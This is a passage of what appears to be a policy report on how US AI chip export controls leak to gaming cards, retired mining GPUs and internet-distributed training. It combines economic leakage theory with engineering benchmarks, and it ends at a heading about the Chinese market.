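Still, a federal registry of private machines would be easier to run with the states' help, and Washington could not force them to give it. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress may not order local officials to run background checks on handgun buyers. The same principle would apply to checks on graphics card buyers. In a state with a right-to-compute law, federal agents would probably have to do that work themselves.

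## Economic theory: how partial controls shift demand

Economists have long studied rules that, like the chip controls, cover only some competing goods. Most of this work is about environmental policy, where a carbon price in one region can push production into another that has none. Economists use these models to measure how much of a restricted activity reappears elsewhere. They also use them to predict other reactions, such as sellers designing products around a rule and buyers making purchases before it starts.

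### Elasticity and leakage

Gaming cards and data-center GPUs are substitutes if a higher price for one leads people to buy more of the other. The cross-price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond:

cross-price elasticity = % change in purchases of gaming cards ÷ % change in the price of data-center GPUs

If data-center GPUs became 50% more expensive and AI users bought 20% more gaming cards as a result, the cross-price elasticity would be 0.4. A negative figure would mean that people use the two goods together, like chips and the cables that link them. An export ban makes a chip more expensive to obtain because the buyer must pay a smuggler's markup or rent abroad, and economists can treat that extra cost as a price rise.

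Governments care more about how much of the computing power they removed comes back. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, defines the leakage rate as the increase outside a rule's reach divided by the decrease inside it. For chips, with both quantities in H100-equivalents:

leakage rate = increase in unregulated purchases ÷ decrease in regulated purchases

Suppose a control cuts a country's purchases of regulated chips from 100 units to 60, while its purchases of unregulated ones rise from 10 to 22. The leakage rate is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%, and total purchases fall from 110 units to 82. On paper, about 29 RTX 5090s would supply the 12 extra units.

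Unregulated purchases more than doubled here but replaced less than a third of what the control removed, because they started from a low base. The two measures are related as follows:

leakage rate = (cross-price elasticity ÷ own-price elasticity) × (unregulated purchases ÷ regulated purchases)

Own-price elasticity is the percentage fall in purchases of regulated chips for each 1% rise in their price. If the control raised the effective price by 50%, the cross-price elasticity is 120 ÷ 50 = 2.4 and the own-price elasticity is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. Their ratio is 3, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives the same 30%. A doubling of gaming-card sales is therefore weak evidence of high leakage.

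The effect of a control should be measured against what buyers would have bought without it, not what they bought the year before. If purchases of regulated chips would have grown from 100 to 150 units without the control but instead fall to 60, the control removes 90 units, and 12 extra units of other hardware replace only about 13% of them.

Ritz adds a correction for how much pollution the exempt firms cause per unit of output. For chips, the equivalent correction is for how much useful work a chip does per unit of rated performance. If slow links halve the useful work that gaming cards do in a training job, leakage falls from 30% to 15%. On a small model whose speed depends on memory, an RTX 5090 does about a quarter more work than expected from its rating, and leakage rises to about 38%.

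### Substitutes in fixed supply

The 30% figure holds only if sellers can provide 12 more units at the old price. If no more units exist, buyers bid up the price until demand falls back to 10.

| H100-equivalents | Before the control | After, if supply can grow | After, if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated purchases | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Unregulated purchases | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 82 | 70 |
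| Leakage rate | – | 30% | 0% |

Old chips come closest to this case. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running language models on second-hand V100s, data-center GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2017. Their price fell from about $215 to between $50 and $60 in two years because data centers were retiring more of them than buyers wanted. According to the paper, if many organizations copied its approach, prices would probably rise and reduce the savings.

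Most hardware lies between the two extremes. In the textbook model, the share of the extra demand that turns into extra purchases is the substitute's supply elasticity divided by the sum of its supply and own-price demand elasticities. If the two elasticities are equal, half of the 12 units become extra purchases, and leakage is 15%.

Even with a fixed supply, restricted buyers can gain computing power that would otherwise have gone to someone else. A Chinese AI company can outbid gamers for the same cards, or resellers can bring cards in from Europe. The leakage rate for an export control should therefore count all the computing power that restricted buyers obtain for AI, wherever it comes from. The control also redistributes the chips it blocks. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, an H100 that doesn't go to China goes to another customer, and the world's total computing power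 stays the same.

### Leakage to sellers outside the rule

*Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2009) simulated a carbon price on California's electricity industry that exempted power plants in other states. A carbon price raises costs for the plants it covers, so they generate less and electricity prices rise. Exempt plants, whose costs have not changed, can then profit by generating more. In the simulation, the partial carbon price achieved about a third of the emissions cuts of one covering all plants, at more than twice the cost per ton.

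Leakage can be high even with few exempt sellers. In Ritz's basic model, firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to make, given what the others make. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, exempt firms replace N ÷ (N + 1) of the output that regulated firms cut, where N is the number of exempt firms. One exempt firm therefore replaces half of the lost output, and three replace three quarters. For European steel, Ritz estimates leakage of about 75% if the regulated mills cannot become cleaner.

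AI chips fit this model badly in some respects. A gaming card is a poor replacement for an H100 in a large training run, whereas steel from an exempt mill is as good as any other steel. Ritz finds that leakage can be much lower when products are very different, so the theory predicts little leakage in frontier training and a lot in running small models. Leakage also depends on whether exempt sellers can increase production. Chinese chipmakers are less able to do this than a steel mill with idle furnaces, because other export controls limit the machines they can buy.

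*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors minimal chip controls, estimates that US firms would lose about $77 billion in chip sales in the first year of a complete break with China. Firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan, Japan and mainland China would gain about $71 billion, a leakage rate of 92% in dollars. The estimate covers every kind of chip, including many ordinary ones that several countries make, so the 92% rate should not be applied to AI accelerators, where US designs have far fewer close rivals.

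*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses trade data up to August 2024 to compare products that US controls covered with products and destinations that they did not. The controls cut US chip exports to China by 21%. Other countries' chip exports to China rose at first but later fell, with no clear effect on average. Their exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or roughly $11 billion a year. Chinese companies seem to have responded more by buying machines to make their own chips than by buying foreign ones. The customs categories are too broad to isolate AI accelerators or gaming cards.

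If leakage to gaming cards is large, sales or prices of those cards in China should rise within months of a tightening, and by more than in countries unaffected by the rule. The comparison is needed because a new card or AI model can raise demand everywhere. If Chinese sales and prices moved in line with those elsewhere after several tightenings, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

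Smuggling rises and falls with the price gap between the restricted market and the rest of the world. Hwang (2026), in *The economics of compute export controls*, argues that a hard ban creates large profits for anyone who can get around it, and that economists generally prefer taxes to bans for this reason. Smuggling of H200s should therefore shrink if BIS licenses enough of them to lower the Chinese price. If the price fell but smuggling didn't, the smuggling would have to have another cause, such as demand from buyers who could never get a license.

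### Products that sit just below a threshold

A "notch" is a point where a tiny change in a product causes a jump in its tax or legal treatment. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied notches in the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps for less efficient new cars, and in mandatory fuel-economy labels, which show rounded figures. A carmaker whose car falls just short of a cutoff will spend up to the value of crossing it. They found that carmakers adjusted fuel-economy ratings so precisely that cars just qualified for the better treatment.

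The jump is much larger for AI chips. A chip that crosses the threshold can no longer be sold freely in China and needs a license that BIS may well refuse. The theory predicts that makers will place chips just under the threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20 and the RTX 5090D, leaving a gap in the Chinese market just above it. Makers should also cut only the regulated feature and keep or even improve the others, as Nvidia did with the H20's memory.

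How quickly chipmakers can adapt to a limit depends on the change they make. Nvidia needed only weeks to slow the links on existing chips in 2022, while designing a new chip around a limit takes years. The prediction that makers will sell chips just below the limit would be wrong if they gave up on the restricted market or sold chips there that fell far below the limit for no technical reason. But a chip just below the limit wasn't necessarily designed to meet it. AMD's MI325X is just below the limit in the January 2026 rule, but AMD launched it in 2024, so BIS may have set the limit with that chip in mind.

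The November 2026 rule on renting created another notch, for data centers. The theory predicts many rental contracts with Chinese companies just below 12,000,000 TPP per site, and few just above. If BIS collected contract sizes, it could look for that pattern within a year.

### Anticipatory buying

In climate economics, the "green paradox" is that policies meant to reduce future demand for fossil fuels can lead the owners of those fuels to extract them sooner (Sinn, 2015, *Introductory Comment*). *Global Warming and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg and Withagen) describes a weak version, in which announcing a future carbon tax speeds up extraction and so worsens warming. *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg, 2018) calls the paradox the equivalent over time of leakage between places, though a rising tax can also leave more oil in the ground permanently.

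With chips, mainly the buyers act early. Their stockpiling pushes GPU prices up, whereas oil owners who sell early push the oil price down, but both responses offset part of the rule's effect. If buyers in the worked example expect the control and buy 15 extra units the year before it starts, purchases fall from 115 to 60. A simple before-and-after comparison then shows a drop of 55 units, although the control removed only 40. Together with the 12 units of other hardware, the early purchases replace 27 of those 40 units in the first year, or 68%. Because buyers can stockpile only once, the share is lower over three years, when early purchases and other hardware replace 51 of the 120 units removed, or 43%.

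Evidence for the original paradox is mixed. *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) presented the first empirical test, using the years between the announcement and the start of a US program against acid rain. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, but market conditions and other regulations seem to have prevented a rise in pollution. *Going Full Circle*, by the same economists, criticizes most work on the paradox as stylized theory that doesn't address whether the effect is large enough to matter for policy.

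The argument is probably stronger for chips than for mining, because a buyer can place a large order faster than a mine can expand. To prevent stockpiling, BIS gave little warning of its 2022 controls, but buyers also react to leaks and to bills in Congress, which no agency can keep secret. A serious proposal to restrict gaming cards could itself set off a rush to buy them.

Anticipatory buying should appear as a surge in orders in the weeks or months before a rule takes effect, followed by unusually low orders. If orders stay high afterwards, the surge was probably ordinary growth. A binding cap would make this test less reliable, because buyers who want more than they can get keep ordering up to the limit.

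### Innovation in response to scarcity

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. *Directed technical change* (Acemoglu, 2002) shows that inventors respond to more than price. They have a reason to work on scarce inputs because they are expensive, but also on abundant ones because more people use them. Which incentive is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace another.

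Whether scarcity helps or hurts innovation overall depends on the technology. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu finds that a shortage of workers encourages technology that strongly reduces the need for labor and discourages technology that makes labor more useful. AI research seems to include both kinds of technology. A method that gets the same answer with half the arithmetic saves compute, so a chip shortage makes it more valuable. But finding such methods often takes many large experiments, and a developer with few chips can run fewer of them.

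When China limited its exports of rare earths in 2010, foreign inventors found ways to use them more efficiently, according to Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. In their model, this happens because rare earths are hard to replace. Applied to chips, the model suggests that the more easily Chinese developers can switch to gaming cards, the less pressure they are under to write software that needs less hardware.

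Chinese companies have increased their research in response to earlier US controls. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. It compared firms that imported the restricted goods with firms that imported goods the US government had narrowly left out of the rule. The affected firms raised research spending by 49% and patenting by 41%. These increases do not show that the firms caught up with their foreign suppliers.

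Technological progress can slow in a restricted country even as it does more research. In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu built a model in which countries learn from the goods they import, and checked it against US export controls on China. The model predicts slower technological progress in both countries, because China learns less from abroad and US firms do less research. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, proposes tax credits for the US firms that lose sales, because research spending depends heavily on the size of a firm's market.

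The sales that US firms lose can help their Chinese rivals. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) uses a trade model that isn't specific to chips. It finds that when goods are substitutes, the home firm produces more and does more research if foreign output falls. The effect is stronger when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. If b measures the strength of that benefit, a change that would otherwise add one unit to a firm's output adds 1 ÷ (1 − b) units, or 1.25 if b is 0.2. Huawei's accelerators could benefit from this effect, because each new customer gives programmers more reason to write software for them.

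*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) models policies that make foreign chip factories less productive. In the model, comprehensive damage would raise US real income but partial damage would lower it, so partial controls may be worse for US incomes than no controls. The model leaves out national security, which is the main reason the US government gives for the controls.

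Developers can adapt software to the controls within months, but building a domestic supply of leading chips takes many years. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues that the best policy therefore depends on how soon major AI advances arrive. If they take ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chipmaking industry by then.

The prediction about software would look wrong if efficiency improved no faster among Chinese developers than among US developers with plenty of chips. Growing sales of Chinese accelerators are harder to interpret. After Washington allowed some H200 exports, Beijing tried to steer demand to domestic chips by discouraging its AI companies from buying H200s, as another Lawfare article points out. US controls did not directly cause that part of the shift.

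### The missing elasticity

Leakage depends heavily on the cross-price elasticity between regulated and unregulated AI chips, which none of these models provides. With the worked example's starting quantities and own-price elasticity of 0.8, the leakage rate is 6% if the cross-price elasticity is 0.5 and 63% if it is 5, and theory alone can't rule out either value.

The closest measurements concern the price of using AI models, not chips. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run own-price elasticity just above one, so a 1% price cut increases use by slightly more than 1%. Lisk (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and estimated an elasticity of 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed size of the potential market. That assumption hardly changed the estimate of how readily users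 switch within a group of models compared with between groups. It may also be easier to estimate which substitutes chip buyers prefer than how many chips they would buy.

Other work on AI demand rests on even less evidence. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes that the price elasticity of demand for AI computing is between 0.2 and 0.7. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tests whether developers process more text for each unit of output when their supplier's price falls. One method gave −0.12 and another +0.19, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

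To measure the elasticity for chips, researchers would need the price of regulated chips to change for a reason unrelated to demand for gaming cards. But the controls arrived during an AI boom that raised demand for both kinds of chip. A commenter on Hwang's essay adds that outsiders know very little about which Chinese companies rent which chips or how many chips smugglers bring in. The elasticity probably also differs between buyers, so an estimate from a rule that mostly affected people running small models would be a poor guide to the effects of a rule aimed at frontier developers.

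## Engineering tests: what consumer and scattered hardware can do

How readily a restricted buyer switches to other hardware depends on what that hardware can do. Engineers can measure this, even though economists have no estimate of the elasticity of substitution. In published tests, gaming cards run and adapt small and medium-sized models well, and can train small ones from scratch. They do worse when a job needs many cards to work together.

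### Running a model on gaming cards

A model has to fit in memory before it can run at a useful speed. Its parameters take up:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs 500 GB of memory (1,000 billion × 4 ÷ 8). Sixteen RTX 5090s have 512 GB, which leaves less than 1 GB per card for everything else. The machine also has to store intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in each user's conversation, so it would need more than sixteen cards. Sixteen cost about $32,000 at launch prices, slightly less than one H100.

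Once the model fits in the card's memory, memory speed limits how fast it can answer a single user. For a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the card reads 16 GB per token, so an RTX 5090 can produce at most about 112 tokens a second and an H100 about 209, both much faster than anyone reads.

Many of the largest models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the hardware reads only 11 GB per token but has to hold about 118 GB. Gaming cards' slower memory therefore matters less for these models, and their small memory size is usually the tighter limit.

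Gaming cards also differ a lot. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested several on models small enough for an ordinary company to run itself. The RTX 5090 produced 3.5 to 4.6 times as much text as the much cheaper RTX 5060 Ti. With a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the RTX 5090 began its answer after 0.45 seconds, while the RTX 5070 Ti took 5.2 seconds and the RTX 5060 Ti took 9.7. So the best gaming card for interactive work with long documents needs a license exception to go to China, and the freely exportable cards below it are much slower.

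Two cards were only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast as one, and a 12-billion-parameter model gained the least. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* attributes that small gain to memory speed, but two cards together have twice the memory speed of one, so the slow connection between them seems a likelier cause.

How much the connection matters depends on how the software divides the model. Llama 2 70B, for example, has 80 layers, or successive stages of calculation. If each card holds some of the layers, it only has to pass 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, per token to the next card. Even a slow link carries that almost instantly. But the cards take turns, so a single user gets the speed of one card. With many users, the cards can all work at once, like stations on an assembly line.

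If the software instead splits every layer across all the cards, the cards work on each token together and combine their memory speed. But they must merge their results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token. Eight RTX 5090s could read the whole model at 4 bits in about 2.4 milliseconds. If each merge took 30 microseconds, the merges would add 4.8 milliseconds, and the cards would spend most of their time waiting for each other.

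Jobs where nobody is waiting for an answer, such as summarizing a large archive overnight, avoid much of this problem because the software can process many texts at once. *PipeMax* (2026) presents software for such jobs and tests it on servers with eight GPUs. The RTX 5090 server ran Llama 2 70B, which needs 140 GB at 16 bits. For Qwen3-235B, which needs 470 GB at 16 bits, the paper used eight H100s. The RTX 5090 server has only 256 GB of GPU memory, so to run this model it would have had to store the parameters with fewer bits or keep some of them outside the GPUs.

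### How far one card is behind the frontier

The quality of the models that fit on one card matters as much as their speed. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, in December 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74%.

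This is the latest measurement for a single card, and it may understate the real lag. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. A 32-billion-parameter model also needs 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so the user must compress it to fit on the card, and heavy compression can make it less accurate.

More recent figures are available for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months for the period since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. If the single-card estimate still holds, a user limited to one card is roughly another three to nine months behind.

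Some laptops can run larger models than a gaming card can because their processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that a MacBook Pro could run. The top score on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 10 to 47 in the 24 months to May 2026. Scores on the index are not proportional to capability, but laptop owners clearly gained a lot without any change in export rules. Such laptops could be another substitute for buyers who only want to run models.

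### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, usually to improve it at one kind of task. It takes much more memory than running the model, because the computer has to store each parameter's next adjustment and running averages of earlier ones.

*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents software that can train a 7-billion-parameter model on a gaming card with only 16 GB of memory. Training takes about 54 GB, compared with 3.5 GB to run the same model at 4 bits. The software keeps most of the 54 GB in the computer's ordinary memory and moves each part to the card shortly before it is needed. The computation on each part takes long enough that the card rarely has to wait for the next one, and the card reached 70% of its theoretical speed.

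A workstation with four RTX 4090s trained a 32-billion-parameter model at 3,400 tokens a second. At that rate, fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, a large set of examples for one task, would take about eight hours, but training it from scratch on a trillion tokens would take more than nine years.

*MegaTrain* (2026) reports a similar result with an older card, a single 24 GB RTX 3090, which trained a 14-billion-parameter model at about 30 trillion operations a second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the card would process about 360 tokens a second and take about three days to get through 100 million. The test computer had 251 GB of ordinary memory, much more than most gaming PCs.

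Users can adapt larger models by training only a small number of added parameters. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, for example, LoRA can learn two thin grids, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. That reduces the numbers to train from about 16.8 million to 262,000, or 1.6% of the original count. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) uses LoRA for Qwen3-235B but trains all the parameters of four smaller models, the largest with 32 billion. Its main test machine has eight RTX 4090s.

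A restricted buyer who can wait can do a good deal of fine-tuning on gaming cards, using software that barely existed when BIS wrote the 2023 exemption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends at least eight H100s for training models of 70 billion parameters or more and says such work needs fast links, which is sensible advice for a company that wants results quickly.

### Training from scratch

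*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with about 2 billion parameters trained entirely on RTX 5090s. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University in Beijing, used 24 cards at first and then 96. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours, which would cost about $6,900 at the rental price the team assumes. The model beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B on average across 15 tests and came close to its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

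The same researchers estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B cost more than $1.5 million. Most of the difference probably comes from Luo and colleagues' smaller model, better training methods and more carefully chosen data, rather than the cards. The better methods and data would save money on H100s too.

The run also suggests that each gaming card gets less done as a cluster grows. Each card processed about 73 million tokens an hour when there were 24 of them, but only 58 million, a fifth less, when there were 96. The cards were probably spending more time exchanging results, although the team also changed how it divided the work.

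A 2-billion-parameter model is an easy case, because the gradient (the adjustments the cards have to exchange after each step) is only about 4 GB at 16 bits. For a 70-billion-parameter model it would be 140 GB, more than four times the memory of a card. Even without that obstacle, the 96 cards would need about 17 years at their measured speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

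Small image models suit gaming cards well. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes training one on a single RTX 4090 in 149 hours for $49. The card was 1.97 times as fast as an A40, a data-center GPU that is a generation older and has twice the memory. The job needed only about 15 GB, so the A40's extra memory didn't help.

### Limits that the manufacturer sets

Nvidia created some of the performance gap between gaming cards and data-center GPUs to keep the two markets apart. Its gaming cards run at half speed when they multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and add up the results at 32-bit precision. Training usually needs 32-bit precision for these sums to keep rounding errors from building up. In this mode, an RTX 5090 peaks at about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100.

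TPP doesn't reflect this restriction. An RTX 5090 has 42% of the TPP of an H100, but only about 21% of its peak speed for most training. Matching the peak training speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 47,000 RTX 5090s, rather than the 24,000 that TPP implies, even if their links were as fast as the H100s'.

The restriction also lowers the peak speed against which the tests measure consumer cards. Schultheis and Alistarh report that their RTX 4090s reached 51% of peak speed on the 32-billion-parameter model, while the L40S, a data-center card, reached 29%. But Nvidia does not halve the L40S's speed in this mode, so its peak is more than twice as high, and it was probably somewhat faster in absolute terms.

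Recent gaming cards also cannot send data directly to each other over PCIe, so they have to pass it through the computer's main memory, which adds delay. Schultheis and Alistarh avoided some of this delay by keeping a shared copy of the parameters in main memory, so the cards did not have to send them to each other repeatedly.

IAPS also notes that using gaming cards in a data center breaks Nvidia's driver license, so a company that does this may get no technical support or warranty. The cards are also an awkward shape for servers. IAPS considers all of this manageable with a substantial engineering effort. The license terms are probably the weakest of these obstacles for a Chinese buyer, since Nvidia would have to find out about the breach and then enforce the license in China.

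Before the RTX 5090 went on sale, IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035. It based the estimate on published research and expert interviews, not direct testing. The estimate now seems to understate the gap, because an H100 has 4.7 times the RTX 5090's peak training speed even before accounting for the links between chips, and newer data-center chips are faster still.

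Gaming cards still offer more peak training speed per dollar. An RTX 5090 launched at about one-seventeenth of the H100's price, which works out to about 3.6 times as much speed per dollar. In a large cluster, slow links, extra servers and electricity reduce that advantage. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts and an H100 can draw 700, so gaming cards use nearly four times as much power for the same training speed. Replacing 10,000 H100s would take about 27 megawatts for the cards alone, instead of 7. That difference could decide whether a large cluster is worth building, though power hardly matters to someone with one card.

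The future gap between gaming cards and data-center GPUs may depend on the task. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. A gaming card that keeps up in memory could therefore fall far behind in training but still run models reasonably well.

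### Retired mining cards

Nvidia once sold processors made only for mining cryptocurrency, and many were no longer needed after Ethereum, the main currency mined on GPUs, stopped using mining in 2022. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) tested whether one of them, the CMP 170HX, could ease the chip shortage that export controls had caused in China. The CMP 170HX has the same basic design as the A100, a data-center GPU that the controls cover, but Nvidia disabled much of the mining chip's arithmetic capability. Its memory is almost as fast as the A100's because mining needs fast memory, but it has only 8 GB.

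Xing ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If memory speed had been the only limit, the mining card would have generated text at about 96% of the A100's speed. It reached 39% to 78% of the expected speed, depending on the number of bits per parameter. It did worse at reading prompts, which takes more arithmetic, reaching only 14% to 45% even after a software change. Its power efficiency in generating text was similar to the A100's.

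The card's memory is too small for most current models, and its connection to the rest of the computer carries only about 1 GB a second, so joining many cards together would work badly. Xing estimates from Nvidia's reported revenue that the company sold only 12,000 to 37,000 of them, though the true number may be higher. At their theoretical 16-bit speed, 37,000 cards would equal only about 1,900 H100s, and common AI software could use just an eighth of that speed. Mining cards can help hobbyists and small businesses run small models, but they cannot replace much of the computing power the controls removed.

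### Training over ordinary internet connections

Another possible substitute is hardware spread across many places. In ordinary training, each machine has a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the machines average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Averaging takes a fraction of a second inside a data center, but it can take days over the internet.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over a home internet connection. With an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sending and receiving one full set of gradients would take about eight days. The model's actual training took about 235,000 steps, so training it over this connection would take about 5,000 years.

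In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each machine trains its copy separately for many steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each machine works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round and sends the others only this total change.
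4. All the machines average the changes, apply the average to the starting copy, and begin the next round.

The last step follows this formula:

new model = old model − α × average of (old model − each machine's model)

α sets how far the model moves in each round. If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the machines' models. The machines communicate once per round instead of once per step, so a round of 500 steps reduces traffic 500-fold. The DeepMind researchers found only a small loss of quality with rounds that long.

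The loss grows with the number of machines because the copies drift apart. Going from one machine to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computing as a single data center to produce an equally good model, which would be a serious obstacle for someone whose main problem is a shortage of chips.

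Later versions also shrink each message. SparseLoCo, for example, divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each machine saves the changes it did not send and adds them to its changes in the next round.

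### The largest public runs

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72.7 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, making it the largest public run over the internet when they published it in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did at some point. An automated system checked each contribution and paid participants through a blockchain.

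The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so their chips were working about 94.5% of the time. The figure was only about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet with DiLoCo, even though its machines synchronized less often.

These runs used scattered data-center GPUs rather than consumer hardware. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful GPUs, and INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s. One reason is memory. Every participant in a DiLoCo run needs a full copy of the model, and training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or around 1.2 TB for a model the size of Covenant-72B. Eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of memory, while eight consumer RTX 5090s have 256 GB.

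The participants probably needed unusually good internet connections too. Lidin and colleagues assume a download speed of at most 500 megabits a second for each "node", which many homes have. At that speed, downloading twenty compressed updates of about 2 GB each would take more than ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The limit makes sense if it applies to each of a participant's eight GPUs, for a total of about 4 gigabits a second.

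| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s in one cluster |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 112 H100s over the internet |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Up to 20 participants per round, each with at least eight B200s |
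| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | xAI's own data center |

Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's model, but did slightly worse on some tests of common sense. Meta trained its model on nearly twice as many tokens, so training over the internet does not seem to have reduced quality much. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that another group trained over the internet, but it scored only 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would produce.

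Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so by March 2026 the largest runs probably used closer to 3,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

Training runs over the internet have grown faster, by about twentyfold a year since 2020, but they started very small. Epoch AI think such runs could technically reach frontier scale and that the harder problem is gathering enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's own computers. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, enough to train a leading model of 2023 or 2024 but not a current one. This assumes AI training could use those computers as efficiently as the protein simulations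 did.

Gaming cards could play a larger part in other kinds of distributed training. The company Pluralis Research splits the model itself between participants, so nobody needs enough memory to hold all of it. It has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way with volunteers. The approach becomes more efficient with larger models, because doubling a layer's width quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data passed between participants.

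Reinforcement learning may suit scattered hardware even better. In this kind of training, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer uses the best ones to improve the model. Generating attempts is inference, which gaming cards do relatively well, and the machines doing it can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Those machines used about four times as much computing as the ones that did the training.

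Distributed training can make a restricted country's chips in different places more useful, though it does not add to their number. That matters for rules that count computing power site by site. BIS's November 2026 rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers. Sites that exchange updates every 20 minutes would probably count as linked, but they do not need the dedicated high-speed connections that would make the link obvious. Covenant-72B used just under half of the 10<sup>24</sup> operations that the draft treaty on superintelligence would allow in a training run. A simulation published in May 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, suggests that training above legal thresholds may be feasible on hardware below registration limits, at a higher cost.

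## Market observations: gaming cards and cut-down accelerators in China

Chinese buyers have had legal substitutes for restricted chips since the first controls, and many have bought them for AI work. The evidence comes mostly from shop prices, reported orders and a few visits to workshops. It establishes that substitution happens, but allows only rough estimates of how much computing power the substitutes supply.

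### The RTX 4090 in October 2023

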